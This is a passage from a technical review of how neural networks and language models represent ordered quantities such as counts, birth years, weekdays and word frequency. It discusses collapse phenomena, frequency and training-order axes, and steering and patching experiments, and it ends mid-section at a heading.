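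Separate evidence for tuned populations comes from *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* (Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin, 2026), in which ten people were scanned while a marker moved along the first seven positions of a winding row of shapes. Parts of the parietal and premotor cortex responded most to particular positions. The tuning was wider for later positions, much as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku widen for longer counts, and less of the cortex preferred those positions. Similar units appeared in image-recognition networks that had not been trained on order. But the brain responses did not generalise to letters of the alphabet, so the same tuning may not extend to an arbitrary learned order.

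Neural recordings during transitive inference don't fit a simple line or stable tuning to single items. In *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Munoz, Jensen and colleagues (2020) recorded 117 neurons while two monkeys learned new orders of seven pictures, seeing two pictures at a time. Firing varied with the difference between the two ranks and, in most neurons, more strongly with their sum. An animal can't work out which picture to choose from the sum alone, because the sum is the same whichever side the higher-ranking picture is on. Neurons were selective for the rank of an individual picture only during learning.

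Curves also occur when a task seems to need only a comparison. *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex follows a curve as the value of an offer changes. According to the paper, researchers consider a straight arrangement important for consistently choosing the better option. If the curve contributes to irrational choices, as the title suggests, it has a drawback as well as any possible benefit.

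Differences in how neurons respond may be enough to explain some of these curves. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* compares recordings with a model network whose excitatory neurons respond in only two ways. In the model, the activity for a single decision variable spans two dimensions. The real neurons responded in many different ways, and their activity spanned many more dimensions, with the first three components accounting for 56.0, 26.8 and 5.2 per cent of the variance.

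### What would separate function from statistics

The functional account attributes a bend to what the network has to output, and the statistical account to patterns in the input. Both predict smooth waves, ringing and a well-ordered curve, so another plot of such a curve would not favour either.

The statistical account explains months and years better, because simple word-embedding models form the same curves as language models. It explains character counts less well. The count isn't written in the text, and apart from line breaks, it presumably has little effect on which words appear. The model has to calculate the count, and the curve's shape suits the comparison the model makes next.

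People given the same input can arrange it differently. In one part of *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, 27 people saw the same eight comparisons among eight pictures, four times each. All but one settled on their own consistent but wrong order. The experiment used MEG, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Between 685 and 775 milliseconds after a picture appeared, pictures closer together in a person's own order evoked more similar responses than they had before learning (p = 0.041). Other people's orders fit the responses less well (p = 0.01).

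The effect depends on two analysis choices. It was not significant when the researchers did not subtract the measurements from before learning (p = 0.13), or when they included three participants they had excluded for poor performance (p = 0.089). The test also measures only whether nearby ranks have similar responses, which is true on both a line and a horseshoe, so it cannot distinguish the two shapes.

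A direct test of whether the bend comes from the input or the output would train two networks on the same inputs, differing only in their output. One would output which of two values is larger, and the other would identify each value exactly through a linear layer. If the bend comes from the input, both networks' representations should form the same curve. If it comes from the output, the first network's representations should lie closer to a straight line, and the second's should use more dimensions as the number of values grows. The comparison between regression and unordered classification for predicting age from photographs of faces already provides part of this test.

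The opposite experiment would keep the output fixed and change which values occur together in the input. The curve's shape or order should then change if the curve comes from the input statistics, but not if it comes from the task.

Flattening the curve inside a trained model would test whether the model uses the curve to identify exact values. If, after flattening, the model could still compare values but no longer give exact answers, then it had been using the curve this way. This would not show that the model needed a curve in the first place, because its later layers learned to use whatever shape the earlier layers produced.

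## Lines that carry no order, or the order of something else

Most of the lines and curves described so far put items in a meaningful order. But vectors can also concentrate along one direction because a network has lost information, as with over-compressed regression features, or because a few outliers account for most of the variance. Other lines order items by a quantity that researchers didn't mean to study, such as word frequency.

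### Attention that makes tokens alike

Apart from a linear map, an attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the input vectors. Averaging makes vectors more alike, and repeating it can make them identical.

Suppose two tokens have the vectors c + (D/2)u and c − (D/2)u. Here c is the part they share, u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to c, and D is the distance between the tokens. If each token always gave itself a weight of 0.75 and the other token 0.25, the distance would halve in every layer. In a transformer, however, the weights depend on the vectors. If the attention score is simply the inner product, each token scores itself higher than the other by D²/2. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that differ by tanh(D²/4), so the new distance is

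D′ = D · tanh(D²/4)

which is about D³/4 when D is small. Starting from D = 1, three layers reduce the distance to 0.245, then 0.0037, then 0.00000001. The collapse speeds up because tokens that are more alike attend to each other more evenly.

*Attention is Not All You Need* proves a general version for many tokens and attention heads. If the weights are small enough, the differences between tokens after L layers are bounded by an expression containing the initial differences raised to the power 3^L, and all the tokens converge to the same vector. PCA without centring would then show a single dominant direction, even though the tokens form a point rather than a line and so have no order along it.

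Transformers avoid this mainly through skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. With them, the new distance in the example is D(1 + tanh(D²/4)), so the distance never shrinks. The shared part c doubles, though, so the tokens still become more alike in relative terms, by a factor of about two per layer. Removing the skip connections from three trained language models (BERT, Albert and XLNet) made the tokens collapse rapidly.

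More recent work finds partial collapse in complete transformers. In GPT-2 Medium and a vision transformer, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found large groups of perfectly aligned tokens alongside others that remained distinct. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that token vectors grow more alike in the late layers of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is a problem for search systems that use these vectors to tell texts apart. Skip connections don't rule out full collapse. *Force without transmission* deliberately drove small transformers of 12 and 24 layers into a state where a continuous measure of rank fell below 1.5.

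A collapse of this kind may not show up in a model's scores. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) examines systems that convert a graph into a vector and give that vector to a language model in place of a word. The final conversion step raised the cosine similarity between vectors for different graphs from 0.42–0.69 to 0.985–0.998. Systems with equally collapsed vectors got very different scores on their tasks.

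### Dimensions lost in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, called augmentations, and trains the network to give them similar vectors while pushing the vectors of different images apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained the contrastive method SimCLR on ImageNet. A number of the 128 dimensions ended up with almost no variance, although one would expect the repulsion to spread the vectors over all of them. They found two causes in linear networks.

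**Strong augmentation.** In a one-layer network with weights W, training follows

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁)

where Σ₀ measures how much different images differ and Σ₁ how much two versions of the same image differ. If these variances are a and b in some direction, the weight in that direction changes as e^((a−b)t) while they stay fixed. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, it halves every 1.4 units of time. If the augmentations change brightness more than brightness varies between images, for example, the network discards brightness.

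**Aligned layers.** With two layers, dimensions can disappear even when the augmentation is weak. Training aligns the layers, so that each direction leaving the first layer enters the second along a matching direction. Let s be the product of the two layers' weights along such a direction, and x the amount by which the data variance exceeds the augmentation variance there. If the two layers have equal weights, the equations that Jing and colleagues derive give

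ds/dt = 2xs²

Strong directions therefore grow disproportionately fast. Suppose x is 1 in two directions whose strengths start at 0.2 and 0.1. After two units of time, the strengths are 1 and 0.17. If the data vary equally in both directions, the first-component share has risen from 0.80 to 0.97. In a one-layer network, both strengths would grow at the same rate and the share would stay at 0.80. The dominant direction in this example is the one that happened to start stronger because of the random initial weights, so the resulting line need not represent any particular property of the images.

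Later studies found other causes of collapse. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) shows that too high a learning rate can make the repulsion overshoot and push all the vectors into a one-dimensional subspace. *Learning to Compress* (2025) studied language models trained to compress long texts into a few vectors, and found that the severity of the collapse depended on which of two loss functions was used.

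### Collapse and expansion during pretraining

Researchers in contrastive learning usually treat low dimensionality as a defect, but in language models its relation to performance is less simple. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through their saved checkpoints. At each one, they collected the last-layer vector of the final token for about 15,000 passages of web text.

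They used two measures of concentration. If pᵢ is the share of variance on component i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Like the participation ratio, RankMe equals D when D components have equal variance, but it gives more weight to small components. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, RankMe is 1.38 and the participation ratio is 1.22. The other measure, αReQ, is the exponent α in the power law vᵢ ∝ i^(−α), so a higher value means the variance is more concentrated.

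The training loss fell steadily, but the geometry went through three phases. While the learning rate was still rising, the vectors collapsed onto a few dominant directions. Then they expanded, and RankMe grew two- to threefold. Finally, they contracted again along the leading components. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also reports the early collapse in Pythia. Within a few training steps, the average cosine similarity between vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9, and the models answered many prompts by repeating a single token, such as a line break.

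The later contraction differed because the models kept improving. During the expansion, their predictions came to match the statistics of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the contraction. Li and colleagues stress that these findings are correlations. Still, greater concentration can accompany either degenerate output or better answers.

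They also tested whether the dominant directions matter for answering multiple-choice science questions (the SciQ test), where guessing gets about a quarter right:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

The ten directions with the most variance were neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. Removing the top 50 made little difference either.

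To explain the phases, Li and colleagues used a small linear model with the same kind of loss. All three phases appeared only if some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The model separated common classes first, and later had to reuse directions that were already strong to separate the rare ones. As in the two-layer contrastive network, strong directions grew fastest. Uneven word frequencies may therefore be one reason language models' representations are concentrated.

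### Axes ordered by word frequency

Frequency can also put vectors in order. A language model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with softmax. If the context provides no clues, a sensible prediction is each token's overall frequency p. To make that prediction, the model needs a final vector d with softmax(Wd) = p, or

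Wd = log p + constant

The positions of the rows of W along d must then follow log frequency. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to find such a direction in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In every model, a plot of the first two principal components shows the order, with rare tokens at one end and punctuation and articles at the other.

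The direction is absent before training and, in Pythia, mostly forms within a few hundred steps. This may help explain the early collapse. A model that has learned little except word frequencies makes the same prediction for every prompt, so its final vectors need not differ.

Much older word-embedding models have frequency axes too. Common and rare words appear in different contexts, so the order of words along these axes could reflect meaning, but two experiments separate frequency from context. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) put made-up words into the training text at different frequencies and found that the direction of their vectors shifted smoothly with frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained models on Wikipedia with all its words shuffled and found that frequent words still had vectors more similar to one another than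 to those of rare words.

A likely cause is how much training each word receives. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the vectors of frequent words settle early, while those of most rarer words remain correlated with their random starting values.

This is a problem when studying ordered words, because their frequency often follows the same order. For example, small numbers are usually more common in text than large ones, so a frequency axis would put number words roughly in numerical order even if the embeddings encoded nothing about numerical size.

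In a language model's middle layers, the first principal component often results from the enormous values that some tokens produce. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that because of these values, it held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in those layers across ten models. Without the first token of each text, its share fell from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but remained at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so leaving out that token does not always remove the effect.

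### Popularity in recommender systems

Many recommender systems give each user and each item a vector and use the inner product to predict how much the user will like the item. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) put these predicted scores in a table with one row per user and one column per item, and found its leading direction by singular value decomposition, which works like PCA without centring. They measured an item's popularity by the number of users who had interacted with it. The cosine between the leading direction and item popularity was above 0.98 in three models and three datasets.

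This is less surprising than it looks, because the data were not centred. The leading direction of uncentred data tends to lie close to the average row, and an item's average predicted score should roughly follow its popularity. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) reports a popularity axis in the item vectors, but defines it as the difference between the average vectors of popular and unpopular items, which guarantees some correlation with popularity. The paper's explanation is still plausible. Each interaction pulls an item's vector towards the user's, and popular items have many more interactions.

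The axis affects which items are recommended. If the vectors had only one dimension, the score would be a user's number times an item's number, and all users with a positive number would get the same ranking. With more dimensions, rankings can reflect individual taste. Lin and colleagues found that reducing the number of dimensions made the leading direction more dominant and the recommendations more biased towards popular items. In their Douban dataset, the most popular fifth of the items accounted for 86.3 per cent of interactions but more than 99.7 per cent of one model's recommendations.

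### The order in which a model learned its facts

An axis can also follow the order in which a model saw its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave 16,000 famous people random made-up names and divided the people into six groups. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another, with five passes per group. They then asked the model about the names in a form not used in finetuning, such as "What does X mean?", and averaged its activations for each group.

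The averages of the six groups lay in training order along an axis from the first group to the last. A random walk would also fall in order along such an axis, but two other results are evidence against one. The axis, calculated from two finetuning runs, also ordered the groups in two further runs with different names. An axis from the fifth group to the sixth also put the earlier groups in order, whereas a random walk would leave the first five groups at the same point on that axis, because its steps are perpendicular. Weight decay cannot be the cause, because the finetuning didn't use it.

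A linear probe distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. Accuracy was 50 per cent when the researchers mixed the groups from the start or shuffled the probe's labels. After extra finetuning to state which stage a name came from, a model trained in two stages answered correctly for 79.8 per cent of new names. This shows that the model can access the information, though it may not normally do so.

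The first principal component accounts for 72 per cent of the variance among the six averages, not far above the 64 per cent for a six-point random walk. The plane of the first two components contains only 1.13 per cent of the variance in the model's activity for individual prompts, so a researcher who looked only at the dominant components of that activity would miss the axis.

It is also unclear what the axis measures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end, which suggests recency. But tripling the number of passes for a group also moved it in that direction, and names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end, so the axis could reflect familiarity. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, the groups were equally recent, but a probe could still distinguish the first from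 the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, which recency alone does not explain.

The researchers checked whether the probes relied on simpler differences between early and late names. They selected subsets in which the two groups had matching distributions of six activity statistics, such as overall size, and other subsets matched on seven output statistics, such as the model's confidence. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched subsets did about as well as probes trained on random subsets of the same size.

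Training order could easily mislead a study of dates. If a model learned about events in chronological order, an axis of training order would look like an axis of historical time.

### Telling the cases apart

A first check is to correlate positions on the axis with every plausible rival quantity as well as the intended one. Suppose positions on an axis have a correlation of 0.80 with numerical rank and −0.85 with log frequency, while rank and log frequency have a correlation of −0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between position and rank, with frequency held fixed, is

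(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.90²)] = 0.15

The partial correlation between position and frequency, controlling for rank, is −0.50. Frequency therefore explains this axis better than rank does, although the 0.80 correlation between position and rank would look convincing by itself.

With only ten items, partial correlations are very imprecise, so it is better to design the experiment to vary one quantity while holding the other fixed. No statistical correction can fully replace this. A researcher can choose items of similar frequency, or add made-up words to the training text so that rank and frequency are unrelated. Retraining on an earlier group, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, separates the latest exposure from the first.

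The remaining check is to remove the axis and measure performance. If u is a unit vector along the axis, replacing each vector h with h − (h·u)u removes all differences along u. The effect on performance depends on the task. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) recounts that earlier researchers removed the leading components of word vectors, which encode frequency, without harming performance on word similarity and analogy tests. But a search engine needs frequency to distinguish words like "the" from words that carry the content of a query. The test must therefore include both the task that the axis supposedly serves, such as comparing two numbers, and tasks that depend on the rival quantity.

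Liu and colleagues rescaled the frequency component of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's final vectors on 1,536 school mathematics problems. Reducing the component to 65 per cent of its size lowered the number of errors by 14.3 per cent, from about 189 to 162. Increasing it made the model worse, as did changes of the same size along a random direction. They chose the best setting using the same problems they used to measure the improvement, so the figure is probably optimistic, and only two of the nine models they tested improved significantly. In one example, weakening the frequency component led the model to write "invited" instead of a comma, and it then included the host of a party in its count. The axis affected a mathematical answer even though it orders tokens by how common they are and not by any numerical quantity.

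## Whether models use the line: evidence from interventions

A probe may read information that the model does not use, so researchers test for use by changing the model's activations and observing the output. Besides activation patching, they use steering, which adds a vector to the activations. The vector is often a multiple of one fixed direction, so researchers can vary the strength of the change by adjusting the multiple.

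How much an intervention experiment shows depends on the prediction it tests. Suppose a researcher shifts the model's vector for a person along a direction for birth year. If the model's answer for the person's birth year changes at all, the direction affects the output. If shifting the vector one way makes the answer later and shifting it the other way makes it earlier, the model responds to order along the direction. If a shift equal to the average gap between the vectors of people born 30 years apart changes the answer by 30 years, the model uses the direction as a calibrated scale. Most of the experiments below test only the first two predictions.

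### Finding a direction for birth years

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, took six numeric properties from Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and prompted Llama 2 with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the vector for the last token of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the network, and paired it with the number in the model's answer. They used the model's answer instead of the true value because they wanted to explain the output, including its errors.

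To find the relevant directions, they used partial least squares regression (PLS). If hᵢ are the vectors and yᵢ the numbers, both with their averages subtracted, PLS works as follows:

1. Find the direction w along which the vectors' positions have the greatest covariance with the numbers. This direction is proportional to Σyᵢhᵢ.
2. Compute each item's position tᵢ = w·hᵢ, and use it to predict the numbers by simple regression.
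3. Subtract from the vectors and the numbers whatever t predicts.
4. Repeat the procedure on the remainder to get the second component, then the third, and so on. The final prediction adds up the contributions of all the components.

Covariance is high when positions both vary a lot and follow the numbers closely. PCA uses only the variation, so it places the ordered coordinate of the five-item cloud third. PLS finds that coordinate first, because the other two have no covariance with rank.

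For Llama 2 13B, PLS predicted five of the properties with an R² of at least 0.79; the exception was elevation, at 0.43. With seven components, the R² for birth year was 0.91. Across the models tested, two to six components generally reached 95 per cent of the best R², and two or three reached 80 per cent. The researchers found nothing with the same method when they shuffled the numbers or used random vectors.

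A PLS model that predicts one number is a single weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, however many components it has. It therefore predicts birth year from a single direction, so using two to six components doesn't mean that birth year occupies two to six dimensions. The later components may only cancel irrelevant variation that the first one picked up.

### Pushing along the direction

Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of one component at a time to the vectors of 100 new people or places per property. They did this in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name. The answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, show what happened:

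| Strength of push | First component | Fifth component |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The Spearman correlation between push and answer was 0.91 for the first component and 0.98 for the fifth, so the direction that best predicts the answer is not always the one that controls it most smoothly. Similarly, elevation was the hardest property to read, but pushes changed it consistently, with an average correlation of 0.88. The average was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, which is not a true scale because it wraps around at 180 degrees.

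These correlations are weak evidence of calibration, since a model that switched once between two answers, halfway through the range of pushes, would score 0.87. A model that stepped through three answers in order, each covering a third of the range, would score 0.94. Real answers do move in jumps. For the German town of Zittau, the correlation was 0.98, but the smallest upward push raised the model's population estimate from 40,000 to 10 million, and stronger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model is more likely to output numerals common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

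The pushes also changed properties they were not meant to change. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Pushing along the birth-year direction also changed death years, with a correlation of 0.68.

Some of this follows from how PLS works. Suppose a vector contains y·a + z·b, where y and z are two properties with equal variance and correlation r, and a and b are their separate directions. The first PLS component for y then points along a + r·b. For people spread over several centuries, birth and death years have a correlation close to 1, so the "birth-year" direction is an almost equal mixture of the separate birth and death directions. A sample in which lifespans varied widely and birth years very little would separate them better. Heinzerling and Inui also point out that changing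 someone's birth year arguably should change the year of death.

Correlated facts are less likely to explain side effects between properties such as birth year and longitude. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general direction for small and large numbers, with the context determining whether they are years or metres. If so, pushing along this direction would change birth years even if the model had no scale specifically for them.

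### Comparing two people

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested comparisons such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" rather than asking the model to name a birth year. With the best of ten prompts, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 75 per cent of the questions about births and deaths, but only 56 per cent of those about latitude, where guessing would get half right.

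The researchers fitted five-component PLS models to the names' vectors and obtained an R² above 0.8 for all three properties. They then pushed the second person's vector along the first component and counted how many answers flipped. For birth and death years, this flipped clearly more answers than pushing it along a random direction, but for latitude the difference was small. The effect occurred only in about the first half of the layers, and Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar limit for birth years.

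This is evidence that the comparison depends on something along the direction, but the test doesn't measure which way the answer changed. If the model uses birth years, shifting the second person's birth year later should turn "no" into "yes", and shifting it earlier should do the reverse. A push that disrupted the model, or made it always answer "yes", would also produce flips. Random directions are also a weak control, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect on anything. A stricter control would be a push of the same size along a direction for an unrelated property. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how the results depend on the size of the push.

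### Logarithmic spacing

If models do place numbers on a scale, its spacing may not be even. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested numbers up to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They projected the vectors onto one principal component and fitted an index β to the gaps between groups. β would be 10 if the spacing were even and 1 if it were logarithmic. In five of six models, the rank alignment was at least 0.93 and β was between 0.54 and 1.33, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or more compressed. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, the rank alignment was only 0.41.

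The result depends on the method and the range of numbers tested. In Mistral 7B, β was 1.05 with PCA but about 15 with PLS, in a slightly later layer. PLS is fitted to predict the numbers themselves, so it favours directions along which large numbers are far apart. Between 1900 and 2000, a logarithmic scale departs from a straight line by less than 1 per cent of its length, so experiments on modern birth years cannot distinguish a logarithmic scale from a linear one.

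A number's logarithm roughly tracks its digit count, so the two are easily confused. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested the effect of length with strings of random letters. In two of the six models, the strings were ordered by length almost as well as numbers were ordered by size, with a rank alignment of 0.89. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, separated logarithmic size from digit count for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Logarithmic size uniquely explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between vectors, and digit count 8 to 15 per cent. In the second half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the distances always matched differences in logarithms better than plain differences. The same held for durations and lengths.

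Cacioli links this spacing to the training text, in which the frequency of an integer n falls roughly as n⁻⁰·⁷⁷. Theories of efficient coding predict logarithmic scales for quantities with such frequencies. Nobody has yet tested this link by changing the frequencies in the training text.

Llama and Mistral compared durations and lengths no better than chance, even though their representations of these quantities were ordered. The questions mixed units, as in "1 year" against "200 days", and Cacioli did not run the planned single-unit version, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

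Cacioli also pushed activity along a direction for numerical size while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was weak, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times as much as pushes along random directions did. In layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The contrast was much smaller in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 and 2.3. The direction is uncertain because Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions.

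Cacioli concludes that the comparison does not come from the best-organised layers. The timing of the intervention may partly explain this result. El-Shangiti and colleagues also found no effect in later layers, perhaps because the model had already copied the information to other tokens. An intervention at that stage would then come too late, even if the model had used the same arrangement earlier.

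### Steering along a curve

Many ordered representations are curved, so moving the activity in a straight line takes it off the curve. Suppose the vectors for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a flat circle, and the output weights for each day equal that day's vector. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the vector has only 22 per cent of its normal length. Tuesday and Wednesday still score highest, but their lead over the other days shrinks by the same factor. The model would still pass through the days in order, but with much less confidence.

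When the curve bends through more dimensions, moving in a straight line between two days can skip the days in between. Suppose the weekday vectors also contain a second wave of equal size that completes two cycles per week. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, those two days each score 0.43 while Tuesday and Wednesday each score −0.18, so the answer jumps from Monday to Thursday.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B and calls them "teleportation". The model answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the activity in layer 28 for each correct answer, reduced it to 64 principal components, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. They drew a second curve through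 the model's output probabilities. Then they replaced the activity with 50 points along either the first curve or a straight line between two values.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from normal outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from normal outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation with distance between outputs, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
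| Correlation with distance between outputs, straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The departure, which is the total distance of the outputs from the second curve, was on average 2.8 times as large for straight paths as for curved ones. Along the curved paths, probability moved steadily from each value to the next, while along the straight paths it skipped values, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day or month.

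These results are useful for steering a model, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the curve. The curved path passes through the average activity for Tuesday and Wednesday, and inserting Tuesday's average just before the output should produce "Tuesday" however the days are arranged. A curve drawn in order through seven unrelated points would pass the same test. The correlations of 0.999 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because distances along both curves add up steps in the same order and would be strongly correlated even if the individual steps had little in common.

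A reverse experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues is more informative. They specified a path through the output probabilities and searched for activity that would produce it. The resulting paths stayed closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. For weekdays, months and letters, R² was 0.75 to 0.78 for these paths and 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, it was 0.47 and 0.24. All these interventions act on the representation of the answer, so they don't show that the model works out "four days after Monday" by moving along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such intermediate steps to future work.

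They also found that a prompt can create a new arrangement. After reading a random walk through words assigned to a 5 × 5 grid, the model represented the words on a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the predicted word while mostly preserving its column, and steering along the other did the opposite.

### When the prompt changes the order

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) tested what happens when a prompt contradicts a familiar order. They told models that the only valid order of the weekdays began, for example, with Wednesday and then Monday. For each day, they averaged the activity at the last token of the prompt over many questions about that day. They then computed the rank correlation between the distances among these averages and the distances around the new cycle, and again for the normal cycle.

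Another experiment tested whether the model uses its representation of the days by replacing its activity at the name of one day with its activity at the name of another. If the question was "What comes after Monday?" and the replacement came from Friday, the model should name the day after Friday in whichever order the prompt specified. Random guessing would succeed 14 per cent of the time.

| Model | Similarity to new order | Similarity to normal order | Swap succeeds, new order | Swap succeeds, normal order |
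|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Both similarities come from prompts that impose the new order. In the larger models, the prompt almost completely overrode the normal arrangement and could even change the type of shape. When David and Fomin's prompt described the weekdays as a family tree, the vectors grouped by depth in the tree instead of forming a ring. In the two largest Gemma models and Qwen 27B, the swap worked in the middle layers and only at the position of the day's name. In the smaller models, it worked only in early layers, where inserting the same activity one token away could also change the answer.

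Averaging across questions may have created some of the similarity seen for the months of the year. Most questions asked for the item one to six steps later. If the activity represented only the answer, neighbours in the new order would share five of their six answers, and even unrelated answer vectors would produce a ring. This cannot explain the weekday result, because every pair of days shares five answers. The new order of the weekdays also appeared with one-step questions alone and in prompts that only mentioned a day.

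The swap shows that the models use the identity of the day together with the order in the prompt, but not that they use the ring. Because the prompt states the order, a model could find the inserted day in the list and copy the next item, much like the match-and-copy circuits in small transformers. In Qwen 9B, the swap succeeded 89 per cent of the time although the vectors barely reflected the new order. David and Fomin acknowledge that they did not test the geometric axis itself, but their claim that the "map is causally used" goes beyond what they tested.

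### Facts found by their order of mention

The strongest evidence that an ordered code controls a model's answers comes from the order in which facts appear in a prompt, which has nothing to do with their meaning. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the activity at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector that should point from the first fact to the second.

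Zhou took such vectors from one set of lists and added them to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. If a new list began "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." and the question was about Petra, adding the vector from first to second position should produce the answer "amaranth". Over all twelve changes of position, Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer in 84.1 per cent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2 per cent. Random vectors of equal length produced it in at most 0.01 per cent. This test counts only the predicted answer as a success, whereas a count of flipped answers includes any change.

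The code tracks the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 per cent of such cases, the activity for a question about the third name was closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts. In Qwen, vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the predicted answer in 65.3 per cent of these lists, while vectors chosen by the order of names never did.

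The positions form an ordered chain, but not a straight line. Four positions spread over three dimensions, like the corners of a tetrahedron. In lists of up to eight facts, the later positions lay closer together. Positions far from their nearest neighbour were easier to reach, and the first was the easiest. Zhou also found that the vector from first to second plus the vector from second to third nearly equals the vector from first to third. This supports the idea that different lists share the same positions, but it would be true of any three fixed points, whether or not they lie on a line. One could test for a line by applying the first-to-second vector to a question about the second fact and checking whether the model answers with the third.

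These vectors work only in a limited range of layers. In one test on Gemma, the success rate fell from 44.3 per cent in one layer to zero in the next. Activity in later layers represents the answer's content instead of its position. In OLMo-2-7B, the activity was organised by the person named in the question early in training, but by order of mention by the time the model had been trained on 42 billion tokens.

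### Unnatural activity

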